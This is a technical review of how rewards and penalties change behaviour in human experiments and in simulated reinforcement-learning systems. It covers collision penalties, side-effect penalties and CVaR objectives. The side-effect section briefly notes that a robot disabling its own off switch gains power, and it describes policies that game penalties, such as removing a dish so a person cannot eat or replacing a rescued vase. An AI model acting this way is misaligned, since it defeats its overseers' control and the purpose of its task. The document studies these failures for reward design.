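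### Rewards and penalties in a timed task

Psychologists have tested how people divide their effort when right answers earn money and wrong answers lose it. Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, used the Stroop task, in which participants see the name of a colour and report the colour of the ink. When the word BLUE appears in red ink, they have to suppress the habit of reading. In the first study, 32 people worked online in intervals of 8 to 12 seconds and could answer as many items as they liked in each. A cue before each interval showed whether a right answer would earn 1 or 10 cents and whether an error would cost 1 or 10 cents.

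Larger rewards made people faster without a detectable change in accuracy. Larger penalties made them slower but more accurate, with an odds ratio of 1.38 for a right answer. Right answers per second rose with the larger reward (model coefficient +0.038) and fell with the larger penalty (−0.026). A second study, with 65 people and an additional 5-cent level, showed the same pattern.

Leng and colleagues explain the pattern with the drift diffusion model, which describes a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. A person answers once the evidence reaches a threshold. The drift rate is the speed at which evidence for the right answer builds up, and a person can raise it by concentrating, which makes answers both faster and more accurate. Raising the threshold means waiting for more evidence, which makes answers more accurate but slower. The researchers assume that people choose the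 drift rate *v* and the threshold that maximise

$$\frac{R(1-ER) - P \cdot ER}{DT + NDT} - E v^2$$

*R* and *P* are the values a person places on a reward and a penalty, and *ER* is the error rate. *DT* is the time the person needs to decide, and *NDT* is the time spent seeing the word and pressing the key, so the fraction is the average gain per second. The last term, weighted by *E*, counts the effort of concentrating against that gain.

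In this model, the best response to a larger reward is mainly to concentrate harder, and the best response to a larger penalty is mainly to raise the threshold. The participants' data fitted both predictions. In the second study, larger penalties raised the threshold (p = 0.008) but had no detectable effect on the drift rate (p = 0.47). In an exploratory analysis, however, penalties raised the drift rate on items where word and ink disagreed and lowered it where they matched. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution.

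The prediction rests partly on the formula's assumption that concentrating takes effort, while raising the threshold only takes more time. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for more evidence may also take effort. *The Effort Puzzle*, an account of the study from the Carney Institute for Brain Science at the researchers' own university, describes both responses as ways of investing effort.

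A higher threshold increases the effort put into each answer and reduces exposure to error. The participant examines each item for longer before answering. Because the interval has a fixed length, the participant also answers fewer items and so has fewer chances to make an error. Both changes reduce the number of errors, but the number of right answers falls too. A brain-imaging follow-up, *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, found the same combination of slower answers, higher accuracy and lower output under larger penalties.

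### Is it the loss that matters, or what it depends on?

Every loss in these experiments followed an error, so they could not show whether people became cautious because they stood to lose money or because errors in particular were penalized. Fahey, Yee and Leng (2025), in *Motivational context determines the impact of aversive outcomes on mental effort allocation*, separated the two. In their study, 91 university students played two versions of the Stroop task with a starting balance of 1,200 gems, worth $12.

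Participants earned gems for right answers in one version. In the other, each interval began with a threatened loss of 300 gems, and each right answer reduced that loss by 1 or 10. The penalty for an error was 1 or 10 gems in both versions. If the prospect of loss makes people cautious, participants should have slowed down when a right answer could save them more gems.

They sped up instead and gave more right answers per second, just as they did when right answers earned more. Accuracy slipped slightly, though not significantly (p = 0.068). Larger charges for errors slowed them down and raised their accuracy in both versions. In the fitted drift diffusion model, larger avoidable losses raised the drift rate and lowered the threshold, while larger charges for errors raised the threshold and had no significant effect on the drift rate. The effect depended on whether the money was tied to right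 answers or to errors, so a loss that a right answer can prevent works like a reward.

Participants also rated how motivated, attentive and hard-working they had felt under each cue. The combined rating rose with larger rewards and also with larger penalties, although penalties reduced output. Participants also found the high-penalty intervals harder, even though the items were no more difficult. Feeling hard-working is therefore a poor measure of how much people get done, at least under penalties. The researchers had not preregistered the study by publishing their analysis plan in advance.

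These designs provide little evidence about whether penalties make people opt out. Participants could not skip individual items, although they could stop answering for the rest of an interval. With a 1-cent reward and a 10-cent penalty, anyone who was right less than 91% of the time would have earned more by stopping. Fahey and colleagues excluded one participant who had responded in fewer than 80% of the intervals. Such exclusions are normal in studies of attention, but they might remove people who reacted to penalties by giving up.

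### Bonuses that workers can lose

Field experiments usually test a weaker change, varying the wording or timing but not the pay. Hossain and List (2009), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, ran one at a Chinese electronics company. Some workers could earn a bonus at the end of the week if they met a production target. Others received the same sum provisionally and lost it if they missed the target. The two contracts paid the same for the same result, but the loss framing raised team productivity by about 1%, and the effect lasted for the whole study.

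Later results vary widely. IZA World of Labor describes a laboratory experiment in which students reached 57% of the maximum possible productivity under a bonus and 74% under an equivalent penalty. *Toward an Understanding of the Welfare Effects of Nudges*, by Bulte, List and van Soest, compared about 1,000 workers in Uganda and also found higher productivity under loss framing. But *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, by Ferraro and Tracy (2022), pooled the available experiments and found an average gain of about 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory studies and only 0.02, which is close to zero, in field studies.

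Ferraro and Tracy also ran their own experiment and asked workers which contract they preferred. Most chose the bonus framed as a gain. The increase in productivity was detectable only among the 20% who preferred the loss frame. An employer who offers loss-framed contracts may therefore get more work from a minority but put off many others, which is again a problem of participation.

The largest warning comes from car sales. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned 294 dealerships to receive sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance, with repayment if they missed their targets. They report strong indications that advance payment did considerable harm, although they call their estimates somewhat imprecise. In an earlier version, they estimated that it reduced vehicle sales by 5% and revenue by $45 million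 over four months.

Their explanation is that a dealer who already holds the money has a stronger reason to work to protect it. Loss framing raises the incentive to take costly measures that reduce risk and to shift work inefficiently between tasks. The dealer may work as hard as before, but on keeping the bonus instead of selling cars. A salesperson has many ways to make a bonus safer, whereas a worker on the factory's production line may have few besides producing more.

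### What does not carry over to a trained policy

People and trained policies differ most in the effort cost *k*. People get tired and have other uses for their time, but effort counts against a trained policy only if the reward function penalizes it or a limit on length or time gets in the way. When the reward depends only on the final answer, *k* is 0. Careful work then beats careless work by 0.3 points even if errors carry no penalty, so in the model a penalty can change only whether the system participates, and it declines once λ exceeds 4.

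If a policy trained with such a reward is still careless, training has not yet found the careful behaviour or has not reinforced it enough. Whether a penalty speeds up either process depends on the training algorithm.

The two-sided trade-off returns when designers deduct points for computation. If every thousand words of reasoning loses 0.1 points, and a careful answer needs 3,500 extra words, then *k* is 0.35 and a moderate penalty for errors can make longer reasoning worthwhile. Doubling the deduction to 0.2 raises *k* to 0.7, and then no penalty for errors, however large, can produce careful work as long as declining loses no points. A deduction for length and a penalty for errors can therefore produce abstention together when neither would alone. The best choice is a careful answer with an error penalty of λ = 2 alone, a careless answer with the doubled length deduction alone, and declining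 with both.

Loss framing has no counterpart in ordinary training. A policy that maximises its expected return gains nothing from a point it receives early and then has to give back, so the contracts in the Chinese factory would be equivalent for such a policy. Loss aversion enters only if the designer builds it into the objective. For a task with a reward of 1 or 0, the disappointment term in the tournament model, p(1 − p), equals the variance of the reward. A training objective that subtracts θ times the variance would therefore have the same effect on the incentive to improve, weakening it on tasks where the policy succeeds less than half the time and strengthening it where the policy succeeds more often.

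The laboratory participants also knew the stakes before they acted and adjusted within seconds. A policy in training usually isn't told λ. It adjusts only over many attempts, and the resulting habits persist after training, when the penalty no longer applies. Experiments with announced penalties therefore resemble telling a trained language model the penalty for an error more closely than they resemble training one.

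Finally, a policy cannot resign or look for a better-paid job. It can leave a task only in the ways its environment allows, and the reward function determines how each is scored. Removing the "I don't know" option does not necessarily stop an agent from declining. An agent that must submit an answer can still submit an empty file, which amounts to declining if the scoring rule gives it 0 points.

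## Simulation experiments with penalties for crashes, energy use and missed threats

In simulation, researchers can change one number in a reward function, retrain the system and see what it does differently. Simulated crashes do no damage, so researchers can also try penalties that would be far too light or too heavy for a real machine. The most informative experiments count completed tasks as well as accidents, because a system can avoid accidents by standing still.

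### Simulated arms that stop moving

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies, most of them to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task the arm faces four coloured buttons and has four seconds to press the one that matches a display. The reward at each step is

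$$r = w_{\text{bonus}} \cdot \text{bonus} - w_{\text{distance}} \cdot \text{distance} - w_{\text{effort}} \cdot \text{exertion}$$

The bonus is 1 when the arm presses the right button, and the distance is measured from the fingertip to that button. Exertion measures how hard the muscles work or how abruptly the arm moves. The researchers call this last term effort. It is a deduction for acting, so it corresponds to *k*, the amount deducted for a careful answer in the question-answering model, and not to the error penalty λ.

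The researchers fixed the bonus weight at 8 and the distance weight at 1, then varied the exertion weight from 0.05 to 20 for each of four measures of exertion. At exertion weights of about 2 and above, success tended to fall and presses took longer. Above 10, with three of the four measures, the arm either could not do the task or could press only the button nearest its starting position. The simplest measure, the squared strength of the muscle signals, tolerated high weights best.

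When the penalty weight was too high, the arm failed in a different way for each measure, because the policy kept the penalized quantity low. An arm penalized for changes in joint torque did not move at all. One penalized for joint acceleration rose but never bent, and one penalized for muscle signals bent but stopped short of the buttons.

A small penalty on muscle signals was sometimes useful. Some arms trained without it pressed the red button with the back of the hand, but this behavior disappeared as the penalty increased. Training without the penalty also did not reliably make the arms faster.

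The button-pressing arm also stayed still, for a different reason, when the researchers kept the bonus and the exertion penalty but removed the distance term. An untrained arm seldom presses the right button by accident, so nearly all its early movements only lost points. Pressing buttons may well have been the best policy under that reward, but the arm never learned to do so. Inaction therefore does not prove that the penalty outweighs the reward for success.

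The arm's performance was far less sensitive to the bonus weight than to the exertion weight. Without an exertion term, any bonus weight between 0.5 and 100 gave 100% success, although the larger bonuses slowed training. Selder and colleagues recommend starting with a distance term and a bonus for completing the task, and adding an exertion term only if the movements are unstable, for instance if the arm trembles. If the arm then fails to approach the target, the designer should lower the exertion weight or raise the distance weight.

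The researchers tested this advice on a typing task. The recommended reward produced character error rates of at most 10% after 2 million training steps, whereas earlier work had needed 5 million steps and a two-stage curriculum. Adding an exertion term with a weight of 1 kept error rates below 20%, so the arm could still type, but the term did not improve its accuracy. The researchers tested most policies in only five short sessions each (50 trials in the button-pressing task), trained some settings only once, and did not try penalties for failures such as a fall.

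### Collision penalties and the parked car

Collision penalties are among the most common reward terms in research on simulated driving, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies a break-even test to several published reward functions to find how far a car must travel between collisions before driving scores better than staying safely parked.

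Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per collision. Driving then scores better than parking only if the car covers more than 100 kilometres between collisions. A beginner that crashes every 2 kilometres loses a net 98 points over that distance. Parking scores better, so training teaches the car to stay parked, where it gets no practice. The paper mentions that starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the driving improves might help. The lunar robot's trainers tightened its limits gradually for the same reason.

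Other designers penalize standing still. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) describes a simulated ship that loses 2,000 points for a collision and a small amount at every step without one. The designers set the small deduction so that a ship in open water has a net reward of zero when it follows its path at a tenth of full speed, and loses points when it is stationary. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives unnecessary idling a weight of 3.5, compared with a base penalty of 5 for a collision.

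A collision penalty that grows with speed can also favour caution. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) multiplies its penalty by 1 + 0.1*v*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. A crash at 20 metres per second therefore loses about three times as many points as a crash at near-zero speed. A car can reduce its expected loss by driving more slowly, even if it crashes just as often.

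### Fewer crashes, with and without more successes

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tests the effect of the collision penalty in a task that involves steering past pillars. The researchers raised the penalty from 0.2 to 5 and to 10, kept all other settings the same and trained ten policies at each level. A penalty of 5 made no clear difference. At 10, the collision rate under training conditions fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. In a test at a size the policies had not trained on, the share of safe, successful attempts rose to 55.6%, which a policy that had merely stopped moving could not have achieved.

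But the benefit was unreliable, as only 3 of the 10 policies kept more than 20 millimetres away from the pillars. The researchers also tried an artificial potential field, a robotics technique in which obstacles repel the robot from a distance, and all 30 policies trained that way kept more than 20 millimetres away. The field gives the robot information every time it approaches an obstacle, while a collision penalty gives it none until it hits something.

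A heavier safety term can also reduce success. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a simulated car has to avoid an obstacle while recovering from a skid. The standard reward gave a success rate of 81.8%. The researchers varied one weight at a time, and raising the safety weight to its highest tested value, 1.2, lowered the success rate. They suggest that the car became too conservative, since a skidding car has to act decisively to recover. Lowering the weight for progress also reduced success, and lowering the weight for stabilising the car reduced it most. Each result comes from 100 test attempts, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

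Crash counts alone are harder to interpret. *The One RING* (2024) reports on an indoor navigation policy trained across many robot bodies. Adding a collision penalty of 0.1 cut the policy's collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of collision-free attempts from 46.9% to 60.57%. The researchers describe the new policy as more conservative. It could have produced these figures by taking safer paths to the same destinations or by reaching fewer destinations.

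The original policy had already learned some caution without a collision penalty, because collisions slowed the robot down and it lost points at every step. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removes the collision penalty from a driving system that also receives a learned reward based on what a vision-language model recognises in the scene. This system had the fewest extreme collisions of the methods compared, although two others matched or beat it at navigation.

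A penalty can improve performance when the system can easily connect it to a particular decision. *MindDrive* (2025) trains a driving model with penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. The stop-sign penalty raised overall performance considerably, which the researchers attribute to its strong correlation with the single decision to stop. A collision may result from many earlier choices, so penalizing it gives the system less guidance about what to change.

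### Did a larger penalty for missed ransomware improve detection?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. A detector can fail by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm. In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning produces better detectors when misses lose more points. They used 2,000 programs, half of them ransomware, and described the behaviour of each with 103 measurements. The detector had to label every program.

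The symmetric reward gave 1 point for a right label and deducted 1 for a wrong one. The asymmetric reward also gave 1 point for a right label, but deducted 2 for a miss and only 0.5 for a false alarm. The researchers tested every combination of these two rewards, four learning algorithms, four discount factors, five ways of splitting the data and three random seeds (starting values for the random numbers used in training), for a total of 480 training runs.

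The arithmetic of the rewards predicts a shift in the balance. Let *p* be the probability that a program is ransomware. Under the asymmetric reward, the two labels are worth

"ransomware": p − 0.5(1 − p)

"harmless": (1 − p) − 2p

The first is larger whenever *p* exceeds one third, while under the symmetric reward the threshold is one half. The new reward therefore favors raising the alarm on weaker evidence. A designer could get the same effect from an existing detector that outputs probabilities by changing its threshold, without retraining.

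Across all of Ferdous and colleagues' configurations, the average share of ransomware missed fell from 3.01% to 2.22%, or by about 26%. The fall was statistically significant for each of the four algorithms. They emphasise a 43% fall, which they describe in their abstract as an average over all configurations, but that figure comes from a single algorithm, discount factor and seed.

The table shows both kinds of error for the paper's recommended algorithm at its recommended discount factor of 0.1. Each row covers 1,000 ransomware programs and 1,000 harmless ones, and each cell gives the number of errors under the symmetric reward, then under the asymmetric reward.

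| Seed | Missed ransomware | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 13 → 10 | 7 → 10 | 20 → 20 |
| 123 | 13 → 8 | 6 → 17 | 19 → 25 |
| 456 | 14 → 8 | 7 → 9 | 21 → 17 |
| Total | 40 → 26 | 20 → 36 | 60 → 62 |

The asymmetric reward reduced total errors only with the last seed, which the researchers chose for their headline result. Across all three seeds, it prevented 14 misses and added 16 false alarms, so in this comparison it mainly replaced misses with false alarms. AUC, which summarises how well a detector separates the two classes across all thresholds, could have revealed a real improvement, but the researchers report it only for the asymmetric reward.

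Accepting more false alarms to reduce misses may still be worthwhile. If a miss does four times as much damage as a false alarm, the asymmetric reward cuts total damage in the table from 180 units to 140. But that calculation assumes that half of all programs are ransomware. If only 1 in 1,000 were, and the error rates stayed the same, the asymmetric reward would prevent about half a miss per 100,000 programs and add more than 500 false alarms. A miss would have to do over 1,000 times as much damage as a false alarm for the change to be worthwhile. Ferdous and colleagues advise recalibrating the penalties where ransomware is rarer.

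They also report that their best detector missed 67.6% fewer attacks than a conventional neural network and raised fewer false alarms. However, this result compares learning methods rather than penalties. They chose this detector by its number of misses on the same test data that they report, which favours lucky runs.

### Limits with an adjustable penalty

Choosing a penalty by hand requires the designer to guess how the trained system will respond. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the acceptable amount of harm instead. Training maximises the expected return *J_R* while keeping an expected cost *J_C*, such as the number of collisions per trip, at or below a limit *d*:

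$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The classic method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The policy learns from the reward minus λ times the cost, and after each round the algorithm updates λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Here η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The penalty grows while the collision rate is above the limit and shrinks when the rate falls below it. Suppose the limit is 0.02 collisions per trip, η is 5 and λ starts at 1. If the system has 0.10 collisions per trip, λ rises to 1 + 5 × 0.08 = 1.4. If the rate then drops to 0.05, still above the limit, λ rises again, to 1.55. Once the rate reaches 0.01, λ falls slightly, to 1.5.

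A multiplier finds a suitable penalty automatically, but it cannot guarantee that the system will do useful work. For the walking robot with a 60-step safe route and a limit of one fall in twenty attempts, the multiplier would hover around 8, and the robot would meet the limit by quitting half the time. The method also adjusts the penalty only after failures have occurred, so the system may break the limit many times during training. Because the limit applies to an average, the system can meet it despite a few very bad attempts if most are harmless.

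Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, became a standard benchmark for these methods. Its robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In the original comparison by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, ordinary algorithms earned the most reward but committed many safety violations. Versions with a multiplier kept violations close to the limit but earned less reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method designed to respect the limit approximately at every update, kept to it less reliably than the simpler multiplier versions.

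Recent work on legged robots often enforces many limits at once. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues review studies in which explicit limits were easier to tune than reward weights, because designers could state them in physical units such as force or speed. But the multiplier methods in those studies need a separate value estimate for every limit, and training becomes less stable as limits are added, so the lunar robot's designers cut off reward after violations instead. Their robot still brought its hand to within 3.22 cm and 6.83° of the target on average, so it was not staying safe by keeping away from the target.

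Strict prevention can also deprive a system of experience. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) contrast methods that try to prevent failures with methods that learn from them, and propose one of the second kind. Their method splits each reward into its positive and negative parts, learns a separate policy from each part and uses each policy to guide the other. They report that in simulated robot navigation it was safer than three comparison methods, with competitive task performance.

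*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) combines a learning system with a safety filter that overrides dangerous commands to a simulated ship. Because the filter prevents collisions, the system never receives the collision penalty and cannot learn from it. The researchers therefore deducted points whenever the filter intervened. In a test of what the system itself had learned, this raised the share of collision-free attempts from 23% to 94%. A penalty for sensor readings that indicated a nearby obstacle worked even better, because it did not depend on the filter.

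### Penalties for side effects

Collision penalties and cost limits require a designer to name the bad outcome in advance. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase that nobody thought to mention. Researchers have tried to cover such cases with a general penalty for changing the world more than the task requires. To calculate this penalty, they need a measure of change and a baseline state of the world to compare against.

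Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures lost options. Let *R(x; y)* express how easily the system can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. With *s* as the current state, *b* as the baseline state and *N* as the number of possible states, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(b;y) - R(s;y),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose a room has ten possible states, five of which include an intact vase, and each of these five has a reachability of 0.9 from the baseline. Breaking the vase reduces the reachability of all five to 0, so the penalty is 5 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.45. Moving the vase to another table incurs almost no penalty, because the robot can move it back.

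Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, uses a collection of other goals, which can be chosen at random. It compares how well the system could pursue each of them after an action and after doing nothing:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{do nothing})\big|$$

Here *Q_i* is the return the system could expect on goal *i*. If an action raises this return from 5 to 8 for one goal and lowers it from 5 to 4 for another, the penalty is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Unlike relative reachability, which counts only losses, this measure also counts gains. A robot that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so it would incur a penalty even though it has broken nothing.

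The choice of baseline strongly affects what the system learns. If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the system is penalised for every later change, including changes that people cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a dish of sushi moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

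Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the system had never acted. With this baseline, the robot has no reason to stop the person from eating. But suppose its task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. In the baseline the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward for the rescue, the robot can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

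A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state onwards. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so putting it back would incur a penalty. This baseline still causes problems when inaction is dangerous. If a car is approaching a bend, doing nothing means leaving the road, so steering safely counts as a large deviation. The comparison must also include later effects, such as a fire that starts an hour after someone leaves a stove on.

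Under both inaction baselines, a system that never acts incurs no penalty. If the penalty weight is large enough, doing nothing becomes the best policy in any task that requires some change to the world, unless the task reward penalizes delay. Under the starting-state baseline, even inaction can be penalized, because the world may change by itself, which gives the system a reason to intervene. In small grid worlds, a moderate weight can produce policies that finish the task and avoid the damage. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported similar results in 2020 in SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

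### How experts choose reward weights

Most designers find reward weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They then used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty to test how this practice affects the rewards. The agent has 200 steps and aims to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty.

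A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

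Changing the discount factor can greatly alter the results of a reward function that consists almost entirely of penalties. One such function deducted 1 point in every state except the one in which the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, which earned 0.1. Over all of training, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger, compared with about 5,000 to 20,000 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. A researcher who tested these penalties at only one of these discount factors could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

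In the second part of the study, 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties.

Only 47% of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy did the intended task in every layout. One participant's function gave the agent −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever, which earned a steady 0.3 per step. Going to the food risked many steps at −1 if the agent became thirsty on the way.

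Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to the way people think about rewards. Most participants (83%) rated how good or bad each state was, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A penalty that seems proportionate for one step may become very large over many steps, and small consolation rewards may total more than the reward for success.

Many participants also overfitted their reward functions, tuning them to one algorithm in ways that made them work less well with others. The researchers trained agents again with every reward function the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of those algorithms. One had discarded a function that scored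 about 138,000 and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

The study covers a single game, and most of the experts were students who had only an hour to work. Professionals with more time might do better, although they also face tasks in which a mistaken reward is harder to spot. Even so, the results suggest that copying a penalty weight from one experiment to another is risky. A collision penalty of 10 worked for some of the pillar-avoiding policies with a particular task, algorithm and settings, but there may be no comparable number for a different system.

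### From the simulator to the world

A simulator registers every collision and can restart from the same state with only the penalty changed, so it is well suited to showing that a penalty caused a change in behaviour. Outside the simulator, sensors miss some accidents, which then go unpenalised, and the physics may differ. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested the effect of one such difference by leaving the softness of lunar soil out of training and adding it in the evaluation. Their robot remained precise on soils from loose to dense. But both environments were simulated, so the test could not reveal an error they shared.

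## Simulation experiments with objectives that weight the worst outcomes

A downside-sensitive objective gives low returns more weight than high ones, whatever caused them, while a collision penalty applies only to collisions.

### Downside-sensitive objectives

A popular objective of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst α share of attempts. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

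$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = E[R \mid R \le q_\alpha]$$

where *q_α* is the α-quantile, the return that separates the worst α share from the rest. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, also give an equivalent form that looks more like a penalty:

$$\max_y \left( y - \frac{1}{\alpha} E[\max(y - R,\ 0)] \right)$$

With α = 0.2, this form deducts 5 points for every point by which a return falls short of a threshold *y*. The best choice of *y* is the quantile, so the threshold moves whenever the policy changes, unlike that of a fixed penalty, which the designer sets.

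Exponential utility uses every attempt but weights them unequally:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E[e^{\beta R}]$$

When β (beta) is close to 0, the score is close to the ordinary average return. A negative β gives more weight to low returns, and as β becomes more negative, the score approaches the worst possible return.

Downside deviation measures only losses:

$$\sqrt{E[\max(0, -R)^2]}$$

The penalty squares each loss, so one loss of 10 points counts as much as four losses of 5. The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight *w* and subtracts the result from the average return.

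Loss-averse utility comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose under risk. The simplest version of this utility multiplies every loss by a number κ (kappa) greater than 1 and leaves gains unchanged. Of these objectives, it is the closest to a fixed penalty because it adjusts each attempt separately, but the deduction grows with the size of the loss. Under CVaR, by contrast, whether a return of −5 counts depends on the returns from the policy's other attempts.

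Suppose a policy makes ten attempts and earns +10 on eight of them and −5 on the other two, for an average of 7. An idle policy always earns 0. The table shows the active policy's score under each objective and when the idle policy scores higher.

| Objective | Score of the active policy | Idle policy scores higher if |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 7 | never |
| Fixed penalty *P* for each bad attempt | 7 − 0.2*P* | *P* is above 35 |
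| Loss-averse utility | 8 − κ | κ is above 8 |
| Average minus *w* × downside deviation | 7 − 2.24*w* | *w* is above 3.1 |
| Exponential utility | 4.7 at β = −0.1 | β is below about −0.32 |
| CVaR | −5 at α = 0.2 | α is below 0.3 |

CVaR with α = 0.2 favours the idle policy because it counts only the worst fifth of outcomes, which here are the two losses. Raising the eight successes from 10 points to 1,000 would not change the score. With loss aversion typical of people (κ of about 2), the active policy would still score 6.

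If these are the only two policies, a training run that ends in idleness has found the best policy under the designer's objective. But suppose there is also a careful policy that earns +2 every time. Its CVaR is 2, which is higher than that of the other two, so a run that ends in idleness has failed to find the best policy, even though its final behaviour looks the same as in the first case.

### Blindness to success

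Greenberg and colleagues built a small maze in which this failure occurs. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of attempts, a guard takes away a random number of points, averaging 32. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the extra steps on the long path lose, so the short path has the better average score. The long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05 because it avoids the occasional very large loss.

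The standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of attempts and learn only from the worst. In this experiment, each batch held 400 attempts, of which the worst 5%, or 20 attempts, counted. The algorithm adjusts the policy in proportion to a weight for each attempt:

weight = R − q if R is at or below q, and 0 otherwise

Here *q* is the quantile of the batch. The weight is never positive, so training makes the actions in the worst attempts less likely but does not directly reinforce successes.

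At first, about 70% of attempts reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long path. The worst 20 attempts included encounters with the guard, so the policy learned to avoid the short path. The share taking the long path rose to as much as 50% by about the 15th batch, but none of these attempts was ever among the worst 20, so training never used them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

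Learning then stopped almost entirely. After about ten batches, the agent neither met the guard nor reached the target in the worst 20 attempts of most batches. These attempts all had a return of −32, so the quantile was also −32 and every weight was zero. The same thing happens in group-relative training when all responses to a question earn the same reward. The remaining changes came mostly from momentum, a feature of the training algorithm that carries earlier adjustments forward. Those adjustments had encouraged the agent to stay away from the target. By the 30th batch, as many as 90% of attempts ended with a return of −32.

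The general condition is what Greenberg and colleagues call a tail barrier. A policy has a barrier of width *b* if the worst *b* share of its returns are all equal. When *b* is larger than α, a small change to the policy leaves the CVaR exactly where it was, so there is no direction in which to improve. They prove that the probability of escaping such a barrier within *n* training steps is at most

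$$n\, e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}$$

where *N* is the number of attempts per batch. To escape, a batch must by chance contain so few attempts from the barrier that a better one slips into the worst α share. With *b* = 0.25 and *N* = 400, about 100 attempts come from the barrier on average, and fewer than 20 would have to. If that does not happen, the policy stays the same and faces the same odds in the next batch. Even over a million steps, the probability of escape is below one in ten million.

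Larger batches make escape less likely because chance deviations shrink as the sample grows. The problem does not appear in earlier convergence proofs because they assumed continuous returns, which almost never repeat exactly.

The test results show that the agent had failed to learn:

| Training method | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR training | −32 | −32 |
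| CeSoR (the remedy) | 2 | −7 |

The third row shows that an agent can be cautious in this maze without giving up the task. Standard CVaR training produced an agent that gave up, which improved the worst 5% from −63 in the first row to −32 in the second. CeSoR's agent took the long path and scored 25 points higher on the objective that standard CVaR training was supposed to maximise. Greenberg and colleagues also trained a different kind of algorithm for CVaR, one that learns the whole distribution of returns, and it ended at the same −32.

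### Hard conditions instead of bad attempts

An attempt can go badly because conditions were hard or because the agent acted poorly. Standard CVaR training selects the worst attempts without distinguishing between these causes. CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimization) makes two changes to separate them.

The first change starts training at α = 1, which uses every attempt, and gradually lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. The algorithm therefore encounters successful attempts before it is limited to the worst ones. The second change runs more attempts under difficult conditions, here with a guard who is present more often or charges more, and corrects for the oversampling. A separate program learns which conditions produce the lowest returns, without any information about what its settings mean.

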